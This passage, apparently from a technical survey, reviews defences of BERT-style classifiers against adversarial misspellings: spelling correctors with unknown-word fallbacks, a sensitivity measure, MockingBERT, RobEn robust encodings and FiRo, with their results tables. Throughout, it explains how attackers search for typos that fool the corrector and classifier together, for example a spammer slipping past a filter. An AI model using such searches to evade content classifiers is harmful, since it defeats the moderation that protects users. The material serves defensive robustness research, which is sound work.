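Shuffling causes errors only when two words share a vector. Apart from errors involving capital letters at the start of sentences, most errors on shuffled text were pairs such as "form" and "from" or "trail" and "trial". Such pairs are rare, which probably explains why training with more context made little difference. Accuracy on shuffled words was 98.69% when training updates reached back over one word and 98.96% over three.

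The first and last letters matter less than expected from the design. A variant of the network that represented each word only by its letter counts, so that "teh" and "the" were identical, still recognised 96.79% of words whose letters were fully shuffled.

### Three ways to handle unknown words

These accuracies cover only words in the network's vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues object that a network with a tiny vocabulary could reach 100% on such a test while ignoring most of the text. Words outside the vocabulary are the best targets for an attacker.

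They trained a smaller semi-character network on 8,544 film reviews, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and had it output UNK for anything else. They then compared three ways of handling an UNK:

- *Pass-through* sends the string to the classifier exactly as typed.
- The *neutral word* fallback replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The *background model* is a second semi-character network, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. It makes the prediction whenever the first network outputs UNK.

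"Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" measures word recognition by putting a random typo in every word of at least four letters, except stopwords. The share of words recognized incorrectly was 10.2% with pass-through, 10.6% with the neutral word and 6.9% with the background model. About half of the errors with pass-through and the neutral word come from words that never occur in the training reviews (5.25% of the test words), which the first network cannot output.

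Using the larger network for everything gave an error rate of 8.7%, worse than using it only as a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to different word frequencies in the two collections of reviews. After the Deadline, the best free spell checker they found, had an error rate of 11.2%.

### Sensitivity

The background model has the best figures but may not be the best defence, because the error rate measures how the corrector handles random typos, while an attacker chooses typos. If the corrector outputs many different strings for the typos of one word, the attacker can try each of those strings on the classifier.

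Pruthi and colleagues call the share of distinct inputs that survive correction the *sensitivity*. Let $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$ be the altered versions of a sentence $s$ under an attack type $A$. Let $W$ be the corrector, and let $V$ be the function that turns its output into the classifier's input, such as a list of tokens. Then

$$S^{A}_{W,V}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right],$$

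where $\#_u$ counts the different values in the list. In practice they picked one word at random in each sentence and tried all of its typos.

Suppose a sentence contains a surname outside the corrector's vocabulary. The surname has 200 possible typos, and the corrector outputs UNK for all of them. With pass-through, which leaves each typo unchanged, BERT receives 200 different strings, and the sensitivity is 100%. If the corrector instead replaces each typo with the neutral word "a", BERT receives the same string every time, and the sensitivity is 0.5%, or one distinct input out of 200.

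That last figure is also the minimum for any corrector, since there is always at least one distinct input. The minimum depends on the number of possible typos. "Movie" has 2 possible swaps and 101 insertions, so a perfect corrector would score 50% on swaps and about 1% on insertions. Sensitivity can therefore be compared between fallbacks, but not between types of edit.

The next table lists both measures alongside BERT's accuracy on film reviews. Pruthi and colleagues ran the attack against the corrector and the classifier together.

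| Before BERT | Word errors (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, no edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | – | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Pass-through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Of the three fallbacks, the neutral word has the highest error rate but the best accuracy under attack. It discards some information, but it also prevents the attacker from choosing among different misspellings of an unknown word. Its accuracy under attack is higher than the background model's by only two points with one edit and half a point with two edits.

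When the corrector replaces unknown words with a neutral word, BERT's accuracy is 88.3% whether the attacker makes no swaps, one or two, because swapping interior letters never changes the corrector's input. When the corrector passes unknown words through unchanged, accuracy falls from 89.8% to 85.5% with one swap and 83.9% with two, because those words reach BERT with the swap still in them. With the neutral word, other edits still lower accuracy. One deletion chosen by the attacker lowers it to 81.1%, one keyboard slip to 78.8% and one insertion to 78.0%.

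The word-level classifier is a sharper test of the argument. It turns every unfamiliar string into UNK, so pass-through gives the attacker no extra options, and pass-through and the neutral word have the same sensitivity, 11.3%. The background model raises sensitivity to 13.1% because it turns some of those strings into real words. Although it makes a third fewer recognition errors, accuracy after one chosen edit is 59.6%, compared with 63.2% for the other two and 58.6% without any corrector.

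Adding the After the Deadline spell checker to an undefended word-level classifier lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 55.8% after one edit and from 40.2% to 37.0% after two. A likely reason is that a spell checker replaces a typo with some real word, and a wrong real word can mislead a classifier more than UNK does.

Sensitivity has limits as a guide to robustness. It counts distinct inputs, including harmless ones. A corrector that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity but make classification impossible. Also, the evidence that sensitivity matters more than the error rate comes from a handful of fallbacks on one dataset.

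### The cost on paraphrase detection

Film reviews suit the neutral word because sentiment rarely depends on an unusual name. Whether two sentences mean the same thing often does. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the corrector on MRPC and tested BERT on 200 sentence pairs:

| Before BERT | No edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
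| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The neutral word lowers accuracy on clean text by five points because the corrector replaces correctly spelled names with "a". Under two edits, it is one point more accurate than pass-through, a difference of two sentence pairs out of 200. Pass-through looks like the better choice for this task, unless the attacker can edit many more words.

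### One typo in every word

Jones and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who could make one typo in every word. For each of six GLUE tasks, they trained a semi-character corrector on randomly misspelled training text and placed it before BERT. The corrector replaced any word it did not recognise with a neutral word.

| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | Corrector and BERT, clean | Corrector and BERT, attacked |
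|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 8.7 | 89.6 | 53.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 10.0 | 80.9 | 30.1 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 17.4 | 87.6 | 52.0 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 0.7 | 75.9 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 1.8 | 54.9 | 21.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 6.6 | 78.2 | 35.3 |

The corrector raises average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 35.3%, but that is less than half of the 78.2% that the same system scores on clean text. The corrector also lowers clean accuracy by 8 points on average, and to 54.9% on RTE, a two-label task where that is close to guessing.

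The results are lower than the earlier ones because the attacker can now choose which words come out wrong and, to some extent, what they turn into. The error rates of around 10% already came from text with a random typo in every eligible word, so the drop does not mean that the corrector recognises words less reliably when every word has a typo. With random typos, a review with 20 eligible words and a 10% error rate has about two wrong words on average. If the attacker chooses the typos, the wrong words will be the important ones.

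The true robust accuracy is probably well below 35.3%. The search Jones and colleagues used goes through the words one at a time and keeps the five most promising texts. To save time, it tries only four random typos for each word of fewer than five letters and only deletions for longer words. It skips insertions and substitutions in long words, which did more damage than deletions when Pruthi's group attacked the same kind of corrector.

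### Attacking the corrector and classifier together

All of these figures depend on an attack that searches for typos that still fool BERT after correction. Almost any corrector would look good on the easier test of finding typos that fool BERT alone and counting how many the corrector repairs.

Suppose the key word in a review has 389 typos, and 100 of them make BERT alone give the wrong label. The corrector restores the right word for 370 of the 389. For the other 19 it outputs a wrong word, and 4 of those wrong words change BERT's label. An attacker who searches BERT alone picks one of the 100. If that choice is independent of the corrector's mistakes, the attack succeeds against the combined system about 1% of the time. An attacker who searches the combined system finds one of the 4 every time. On a test set of such reviews, measured accuracy would be about 99% under the first attack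 and 0% under the second.

The second figure is the one that matters in practice. Every message passes through both the spelling corrector and the classifier, so even a spammer who can only send messages and check which ones arrive is searching for edits that get past the two together.

Gradient-based attacks can also make the system look more robust than it is. The corrector, like BERT's tokenizer, blocks the gradient, so these attacks may fail even though harmful typos exist. Attacks that only query the system, such as the exhaustive search and beam search above, don't have this problem.

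A corrector that uses context also makes it very difficult to measure robust accuracy exactly. Its output for one word can depend on how the neighbouring words are spelled, so the possible outputs can't be listed for each word separately and then combined. Jones and colleagues note that a perfect corrector would avoid this problem by mapping every typo back to the original text. With an imperfect one, finding robust accuracy requires searching the entire typo set. Their own encodings treat each word separately, so robust accuracy can be computed exactly.

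### Correctors that use more context

*NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) is a toolkit of ten general-purpose spelling correctors. It focuses on errors that can be corrected only by using the rest of the sentence, such as "thaught", which may stand for "taught" or "thought". One of its models joins the semi-character vector to the word vectors of ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

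The plain semi-character network corrected 76.7% of about 70,000 real spelling errors in essays by learners of English, and the version with ELMo corrected 79.8%. The kind of misspellings used in training made a larger difference than the ELMo vectors. The plain network corrected 64.2% of the errors when Jayanthi and colleagues trained it on random character edits, and 76.0% when they trained it on misspellings from public lists and search-engine logs.

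They then repeated the attack of Pruthi and colleagues on film reviews, which tests the model against an attacker who searches for edits with the corrector in place. They compared their model only with the pass-through version of the older corrector. The table also includes the 2019 neutral-word results, showing accuracy after one and two chosen edits.

| Classifier input | Pass-through (2019) | With ELMo (2020) | Neutral word (2019) |
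|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 63.2 / 52.4 | 64.0 / 58.0 | 63.2 / 54.0 |
| Characters | 51.6 / 39.8 | 51.5 / 41.0 | 55.2 / 48.4 |
| Words and characters | 61.5 / 56.5 | 64.0 / 54.5 | 61.5 / 55.5 |

Most of the gains over pass-through are small, and two of the six results are worse. For the character-level classifier, replacing unknown words with "a" helped more than adding ELMo, a pretrained language model, to the corrector. That fits the sensitivity argument, since the ELMo version also passes unknown words through unchanged. Jayanthi and colleagues did not test a BERT classifier.

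Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, built a corrector that needs no training on typos and comes close to a noisy channel. It works in four steps:

1. It computes an edit distance from each typed string to the entries of BERT's vocabulary, allowing for different ways to divide the string into pieces.
2. It turns the distances into probabilities, so that nearer words get higher ones. Word frequency plays no part here.
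3. It hides one position at a time, has BERT predict the hidden word from the rest of the sentence, and multiplies the two probabilities: $P(w\mid t,c)\propto P(w\mid t)\,P(w\mid c)$. The result feeds into the predictions for the other positions, and the process makes two passes' worth of such updates.
4. If several ways of dividing the text remain, a GPT language model helps choose the most plausible sentence.

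They tested it on 400 sentences with ten kinds of alteration, including missing vowels ("A mn is drvng a cr"), missing spaces, phonetic spellings and lookalike symbols. For most kinds, it perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than the semi-character corrector or an ordinary spell checker did. The exception was shuffled interior letters, where the semi-character corrector did equally well. A version with edit costs tailored to the alterations matched 27 people recruited online, who had seen three examples.

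When BERT-Defense fails, it tends to produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, it turned a heavily misspelled "Two large dogs running in some grass" into "to the dogs running in the grass". The older corrector more often leaves nonsense. A fluent mistake may be worse for a classifier, because nothing in the text reveals the error.

Keller and colleagues measured only how well the corrector restored the original sentences, so their results do not show how a classifier placed after it would perform. They also applied the alterations without reference to the corrector's output, so they did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

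The same is true of a test in *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks* (Murali, 2020), which put a semi-character corrector before a BERT-based classifier. After two randomly placed swaps, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 91.5% to 86.3%. Random swaps are the easiest case for the corrector, and these were not chosen to defeat it.

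### Vectors fitted to an existing model

A corrector must choose one word, and if the choice is wrong, the classifier cannot recover the original letters. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) avoids this by correcting the classifier's input vectors instead of the text. It replaces BERT's tokenizer and table of token vectors and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged.

The replacement processes text one character at a time with a three-layer recurrent network. At each character it predicts whether a token ends there and, if so, what vector BERT would have used for that token. Jezabek and Singh trained it on 64,000 sentences from books. The inputs often contained typos, but the target vectors came from the clean sentences, so the model learned to produce the vectors of the intended words. When a typo is ambiguous, it can also produce a vector between those of two candidate words.

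They designed an attack that needs fewer queries than the exhaustive search of Pruthi and colleagues, which averaged 1,574 for each long film review. It ranks words by how much more often they occur in one class of the training data than in the other. For up to ten of these words, it tries four random typos and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The table gives accuracy on 500 texts from each dataset when the attacker could also add and remove spaces.

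| Dataset | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | MockingBERT, clean | MockingBERT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (long film reviews) | 88.0 | 58.6 | 86.8 | 69.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.4 | 38.8 | 86.2 | 56.8 |
| Yelp (business reviews, two labels) | 95.2 | 70.4 | 95.2 | 89.8 |

The loss on clean text is small except on SST-2, and the gain under attack is 10 to 19 points. The gain comes from training on typos. A version trained only on clean text scored 53.6% on IMDb under the same attack, five points below ordinary BERT, so character input alone gave no protection.

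This attack does query the defended system, but at most 40 times per text, and it chooses words from corpus statistics without using the model. The exhaustive search took too much computation to run on MockingBERT. MockingBERT's accuracy under attack is therefore a loose upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, and a stronger search might remove much of the gain.

### Generative and off-the-shelf correctors since 2024

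Many earlier correctors hide a suspicious word and predict it from its context, while more recent ones rewrite the whole text. *Learning from Mistakes* (2024) presents a corrector of the second kind for Chinese. Its training includes the model's own mistakes, partly to address the tendency of language models to "correct" text that was already right. The corrector is meant to handle both ordinary errors and deliberate word substitutions, but it is unclear whether it was tested against an attacker who searches for edits with the corrector in place.

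*ProTIP* (2024) compares three ready-made tools, Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer, placed before text-to-image models. All three made the output more stable under character-level changes on an example prompt, and Autocorrect did best over 36 randomly chosen prompts. The method estimates how often random changes alter the image. It does not search for the worst change or involve a classifier.

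A generative corrector may also be easier to attack than its accuracy suggests. The semi-character network with the neutral word can output only 10,000 words and replaces every unknown string with "a". A generator can return any text, so different typos of one word may produce many different sentences, which would raise sensitivity. Testing this requires running the generator once for every typo the attacker tries, and an exhaustive search over one long review took more than a thousand queries even against plain BERT.

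## Encodings that give a word and its typos the same token

Correctors that use context make robust accuracy hard to compute. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem in their RobEn framework by using a *robust encoding*, a fixed table that replaces each word with a code regardless of the surrounding words. The table gives a word and most of its typos the same code, and the classifier receives only the codes.

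Write $\pi$ for the table. The encoding of a text $x$ with words $x_1,\dots,x_L$ is

$$\alpha(x)=[\pi(x_1),\pi(x_2),\dots,\pi(x_L)],$$

and the label is $g(\alpha(x))$, where $g$ can be any classifier. Training needs no special method. The researchers encode the training texts and fine-tune $g$ on them as usual. If all the typos of a word have the same code, the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

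A classifier trained from scratch could use arbitrary symbols as codes, but BERT has already learned vectors for ordinary words. Jones and colleagues therefore use the most frequent word in each group as its code, so BERT receives a sequence of English words, though often an odd one. Strings that the table doesn't assign to a group become [MASK], the token that stood for hidden words in BERT's original training.

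### Words that share a typo

The table starts from a vocabulary of the 100,000 most frequent words in a large corpus of American English that also appear in GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Jones and colleagues treat each word as a point in a graph and join two words when some string is an allowed typo of both. As in the per-word set, an allowed typo is one insertion, deletion, substitution or adjacent swap that leaves the first and last letters unchanged.

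Their example uses five words: "at", "about", "aunt", "abet" and "abrupt". Under these rules the graph has five links.

| Linked words | A shared typo | From the first word | From the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut | insert u | delete n |
| at, abet | aet | insert e | delete b |
| aunt, abet | abnt | replace u with b | replace e with n |
| abet, about | abut | replace e with u | delete o |
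| about, abrupt | abrut | replace o with r | delete p |

"At" and "about" have no typo in common, because typos of "at" have at most three letters and typos of "about" have at least four. They are still connected through "abet", which shares a typo with each.

"Aut" is a typo of both "at" and "aunt", but the table can give it only one code, so if the two words have different codes, the code of "aut" differs from that of at least one of them. Jones and colleagues give a shared typo the code of the most frequent vocabulary word it could come from. For example, "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and it gets the code of "at". A vocabulary word keeps its own code even if it is also a typo of another word, as "form" is of "from". A string that is neither a vocabulary word nor a typo of one gets the unknown code.

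### Stability and fidelity

A good table must balance *stability* (typos seldom change a word's code) against *fidelity* (different words keep different codes). Mapping every string to one code is perfectly stable but useless for classification, while leaving every string as typed keeps all the information but offers no protection against typos.

Stability depends on $B_\pi(w)$, the set of codes that an attacker can reach from the word $w$ by making one typo or none. With $\rho(w)$ for the relative frequency of each word, the stability of a clustering $C$ is

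$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|.$$

The frequencies add up to 1 and every word reaches at least one code, so the highest possible value is −1.

For fidelity, each word $w_i$ has a vector $\vec v_i$ with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Write $c(i)$ for the number of the cluster that contains word $i$, and $m_j$ for the total frequency of the words in cluster $j$. The centre of a cluster, $\vec\mu_j$, is the average of its words' vectors weighted by frequency, and fidelity measures how far the words lie from their centres:

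$$\vec\mu_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i:\,c(i)=j}\rho(w_i)\,\vec v_i,\qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{j}\;\sum_{i:\,c(i)=j}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert\vec v_i-\vec\mu_j\rVert^2.$$

Fidelity is highest, at 0, when every word has its own code. Its frequency weights reflect how often the classifier sees each word in training. If "at" and "abet" share a code, nearly every training example of that code comes from "at", so the classifier learns to treat the code as "at" and makes mistakes only on the rare texts that contain "abet".

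A cluster with total frequency $m$ lowers fidelity by $m-\sum\rho^2/m$, where $\rho$ is a word's frequency and the sum runs over the words in the cluster. For two words with frequencies $a$ and $b$, the loss is $2ab/(a+b)$. Merging words with frequencies 0.60 and 0.01 lowers fidelity by about 0.02, while merging words with frequencies 0.60 and 0.30 lowers it by 0.40.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the five words, with the invented frequencies below. The last three columns show how many codes an attacker can reach from each word under three clusterings.

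| Word | Frequency | One cluster | {at, aunt, abet} and {about, abrupt} | Five clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| about | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| aunt | 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| abrupt | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| abet | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With five clusters, "abet" keeps its own code when spelled correctly, but its typo "aet" gets the code for "at", "abnt" the code for "aunt" and "abut" the code for "about". "At" keeps its code even when misspelled, because it is the most frequent neighbour of each of its typos.

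With one cluster, every word can reach only one code, so stability is −1. The squared frequencies sum to 0.4554, so fidelity is −(1 − 0.4554) ≈ −0.545.

With two clusters, only "abet" reaches a second code, so stability is −(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.07 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.01) = −1.01. The first cluster has a total frequency of 0.68 and lowers fidelity by 0.68 − 0.365/0.68 = 0.143. The second has a total frequency of 0.32 and lowers it by 0.32 − 0.0904/0.32 = 0.038. Fidelity is therefore −0.181. Compared with one cluster, the fidelity loss is a third as large and stability is 0.01 lower.

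The same figures show the reason for the rule on shared typos. If "aet" had the code of "abet" in the five-cluster table, "at" would reach two codes and stability would fall by 0.60. Giving "aet" the code of "at" affects only "abet", which has a frequency of 0.01.

### Connected components and agglomerative clusters

Jones and colleagues build their tables in two ways. The first, *connected component encodings*, puts two words in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. This maximises stability, because every typo of a vocabulary word gets the same code as the word itself. In the example, all five words fall in one cluster, so the classifier cannot distinguish "at" from "about" even though no string is a typo of both.

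The second, *agglomerative cluster encodings*, gives up some stability for fidelity. It looks for the clustering with the highest value of

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of fidelity. (The paper speaks of minimising $\Phi$ in places, but stability and fidelity both increase as a clustering improves, so $\Phi$ has to be maximised.)

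Testing every clustering of 100,000 words is impossible, so the algorithm is greedy:

1. Put each word in its own cluster.
2. For every two clusters with a link between them, compute what $\Phi$ would be after merging them.
3. Make the merge that raises $\Phi$ the most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no merge raises $\Phi$.

With the invented frequencies and $\gamma=0.3$, the five separate words start at $\Phi=-0.784$. Merging "at" with "aunt" raises it to −0.766, merging "about" with "abrupt" raises it to −0.763, and adding "abet" to the cluster of "at" raises it to −0.761. Merging the two remaining clusters would lower it to −0.863, so the algorithm stops. An attacker can still change the code of "abet" by typing "abut", but "abet" is too rare for this to matter much.

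Agglomerative clustering merges clusters only along links, so each cluster stays within one connected component. The published code, *ejones313/roben* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020), therefore builds the connected components first and then splits the agglomerative step into parallel jobs.

### Exact robust accuracy

Because the table treats each word separately, the set of encodings an attacker can reach is every combination of the codes reachable from each word:

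$$B_\alpha(x)=B_\pi(x_1)\times B_\pi(x_2)\times\cdots\times B_\pi(x_L).$$

The sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions in the per-word typo set. Finding the codes they can reach requires looking up only the typos of each word, which takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. If "movie" and "was" can each reach two codes and the other words only one, all the versions reduce to four encodings. Running the classifier on these four determines whether any allowed combination of typos changes the label.

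Running the classifier on every reachable encoding gives the exact robust accuracy, whereas an attack only estimates it. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of SST-2 examples and 25% of RTE examples have only one reachable encoding, so each needs a single run. The average over the six tasks is 46%. Most examples in both SST-2 and RTE have fewer than nine encodings. For the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000, Jones and colleagues assume that the attacker succeeds.

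With connected-component encodings, each text would share one encoding with all its typo variants if every word were in the vocabulary. In practice, this holds for 87% of texts in SST-2 and 40% in RTE because some words are outside the vocabulary. For example, a correctly spelled rare surname may get the unknown code, while one of its misspellings is also a typo of a vocabulary word and gets that word's code.

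The small number of encodings also explains why the attacker gains nothing from editing more than four words. Each word with two or more reachable codes at least doubles the number of encodings, so a text with fewer than nine encodings has at most three such words. Typos in the other words do not change the classifier's input.

### Results on six tasks

Jones and colleagues encoded the text for all six GLUE tasks with the same table and fine-tuned BERT on each task. The robust accuracies below cover every text in the per-word typo set.

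| Task | Plain BERT, standard | Connected components, standard | Connected components, robust | Agglomerative, standard | Agglomerative, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 65.7 | 61.4 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 73.3 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 52.7 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 49.8 |
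| Average | 86.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 | 76.1 | 71.3 |

Under the beam search described earlier, plain BERT averaged 6.6% accuracy and BERT behind the semi-character corrector averaged 35.3%. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true advantage of the agglomerative encoding over the corrector is probably larger than 36 points. The agglomerative system's accuracy under the same beam search was 73.4%, only 2.1 points above the exact figure.

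On SST-2, the agglomerative system reached 80.7% accuracy against a typo in every word, higher than the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reached against a single typo. The first typo set contains the second, but the two groups trained their classifiers differently.

The encoding lowers standard accuracy by 10.1 points on average. The drop is largest on MNLI, where accuracy on clean text falls from 84.6% to 69.1%, and is only 3.9 points on MRPC. On the six-task averages, the encoded classifier gets more texts right than plain BERT once attackers write about 14% of them. On MNLI, the threshold is about 20%. These estimates assume that attackers find the worst typos and stay inside the typo set.

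The results on RTE are poor. The agglomerative system has a robust accuracy of 49.8%, but a classifier that always predicts the more common of the two labels would be right at least half the time, with or without typos.

The choice of $\gamma$ has a moderate effect. At $\gamma=0$ the method produces connected components, and standard and robust accuracy on SST-2 are almost equal. As $\gamma$ increases, standard accuracy rises but so does the gap between the two, so robust accuracy first rises and then falls. At $\gamma=1$ every word has its own code, and the table becomes a simple spelling corrector that replaces each typo with its most frequent neighbour, regardless of context. Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2 validation data, and used it for the other five tasks without tuning. A different value might suit MNLI or RTE better.

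In an independent test, Jezabek and Singh compared the encodings with their own MockingBERT on 500 texts from each of five review datasets. The results below are for the attack described earlier, but without edits to spaces. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text followed by accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | Plain BERT | Agglomerative encoding | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.0 / 60.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 70.6 |
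| SST-2 | 91.4 / 42.2 | 75.8 / 72.6 | 86.2 / 57.0 |
| SST, five labels | 56.2 / 5.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 | 51.6 / 10.8 |
| Yelp, two labels | 95.2 / 71.2 | 90.4 / 86.4 | 95.2 / 88.6 |
| Yelp, five labels | 61.8 / 27.2 | 52.4 / 42.6 | 60.0 / 40.8 |

The encoding lost 5 to 16 points on clean text, which is consistent with the original results. Under attack, it was clearly the best system on the short SST reviews and about level with MockingBERT on the longer ones. The comparison probably makes MockingBERT look more robust than it is, because a stronger search would have more ways to fool it than to fool an encoding with few reachable codes.

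All of these results depend on the attacker following the typo rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the encoding fails almost completely when the attacker is allowed to use characters other than lowercase English letters.

### Reordered interior letters

Jones and colleagues built a separate table for an attacker who may only shuffle the interior letters of each word. They describe each word in it by its first letter, its interior letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter, so "perturbation" and "peabrruottin" have the same description and code.

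If one string is a reordering of a second, and the second is a reordering of a third, then the first is also a reordering of the third, which is not true of single typos. Clusters built from reorderings therefore contain only words that an attacker can turn into one another, with no equivalent of the chain from "at" through "abet" to "about". The rule also covers words outside the vocabulary. Each text has exactly one reachable encoding, so standard and robust accuracy are always equal. Both average 81.4% over the six tasks, while plain BERT averages 86.2% on clean text and 15.7% under attack.

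The 4.8-point loss varies widely by task. Accuracy stays at 87.7% on MRPC and drops from 93.8% to 93.2% on SST-2, but it drops from 71.1% to 61.4% on RTE and from 84.3% to 75.9% on MNLI. Collisions between words like "form" and "from" are too rare to explain much of this. Names and rare words outside the vocabulary may explain more, since inference tasks often depend on them, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

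Sperduti and Moreo trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text after sorting the interior letters of each word. Sorting turns "should" into "shloud", which their tokenizer learned as a normal token. Any reordering of a word's interior letters sorts to the same string, so these models have the same protection as the table.

After 500,000 training steps, the model trained on ordinary text averaged 0.712 over eight GLUE tasks and the one trained on sorted text averaged 0.675. After two million steps, the sorted-text model reached 0.709. The ordinary model did not get the extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that sorting does no harm, but it suggests that longer training can recover much of the initial loss. A third model, trained on text with all the letters of each longer word sorted, stayed at about 0.69 however long it trained. All three did badly at judging whether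 sentences are grammatical. The ordinary model scored 0.195, and the two trained on sorted text scored 0.106 and 0.072.

### What the codes discard

The typo rules never change a word's first or last letter, so all the words in a cluster begin with the same letter and end with the same letter. They may have nothing else in common. Nguyen and Chen (2023) give an example in *FiRo* from a news sentence about *Jeopardy!* host Alex Trebek's minor heart attack. The agglomerative encoding turned "Trebek" into "think", "host" into "heart", "minor" into "mother" and "Los" into "less". "Host" and "heart" are three edits apart, too far to share a typo, so other words must have linked them.

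Words with opposite meanings can also get the same code. "United" becomes "untied" with one swap, so connected components give them the same code if both are in the vocabulary. The same goes for "loving" and "losing".

At $\gamma=0.3$, agglomerative clustering always merges two words that share a typo and have no other neighbours, however common they are. Take two such words, still in separate clusters, with frequencies $a\ge b$, and suppose their shared typo goes to the more frequent one. Merging them raises stability by at least $b$ and lowers fidelity by $2ab/(a+b)$, which is always less than $2b$. The change in $\Phi$ is therefore greater than $(1-\gamma)b-2\gamma b=(1-3\gamma)b$, which is positive at $\gamma=0.3$. Words that share a typo stay apart only when earlier merges have put them in clusters that would not increase $\Phi$ if joined.

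The method loses more accuracy on MNLI than on sentiment tasks. One reason is that the relation between two sentences may depend on a single word, while a review usually contains several words that point to the same label. Nguyen and Chen describe a pair of sentences in which Tom testifies against John and Tom refuses to turn on his friend. The sentences contradict each other, but if "Tom" becomes "Tim" in the second, they arguably no longer do. Changing "Tom" to "Tim" is one allowed substitution, so an encoding that is fully robust to it must treat the two names as the same. If the labels do differ, no classifier can be right on both versions and also give the same answer for every typo.

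The third loss is context, because the table always sends "abut" to its most frequent neighbour, even when the rest of the sentence would tell a reader whether "about" was meant. In Sperduti and Moreo's experiment with hidden words, BERT chose correctly between "could" and "cloud" in 99.9% of the sentences containing "cloud", and between "from" and "form" in 99.7% of those containing "form". For "spectre", which collides with "sceptre", it was right only 39.1% of the time. Context would resolve most collisions, but some pairs appear in similar sentences.

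### Adding context

Jones and colleagues say that robust encodings could in principle use context, but leave open how to do this without losing stability. Once a word's code depends on its neighbours, a typo in one word can change the codes of others.

Nguyen and Chen limit how far such a change can spread. Their system, FiRo, works in three steps:

1. It represents each word by vectors for its first letter, its last letter and the average of its interior letters, so swaps of interior letters make no difference.
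2. It mixes each word's vector $h_i$ with those of its two neighbours, giving $\alpha h_i+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)(h_{i-1}+h_{i+1})$, where $\alpha$ is now a number learned in training.
3. It lists the vocabulary words within one edit of the typed string, always fewer than 100, and outputs the one that best matches the mixed vector.

A typo can therefore affect only the misspelled word and the words on either side, and the output at each position must come from a short list. The vocabulary can still be as large as RobEn's, so the system doesn't have to discard rare words.

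The comparison used ten copies of each GLUE text, with random typos in more and more words. *Fidelity* is the share of output words that match the original text, and *robustness* is high when the outputs for the different copies are identical. RobEn scored 0.678 on fidelity and 0.931 on robustness, so about a third of the words in its output differed from the original. FiRo scored 0.910 and 0.962. Fidelity undervalues RobEn, because a classifier fine-tuned on encoded text can learn what "heart" stands for, but it does measure how much of the text the table rewrites.

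Results were more mixed under attack, when Nguyen and Chen used a beam search to alter up to seven words. FiRo had higher average accuracy than RobEn when the search targeted BERT alone. When it targeted the combined system, FiRo did better with few altered words, but RobEn did better with more than five, or more than three if BERT had been fine-tuned on each system's output. FiRo's better robustness score came from random typos, and the difference between the two tests matches the gap between random and searched typos in the earlier experiments.

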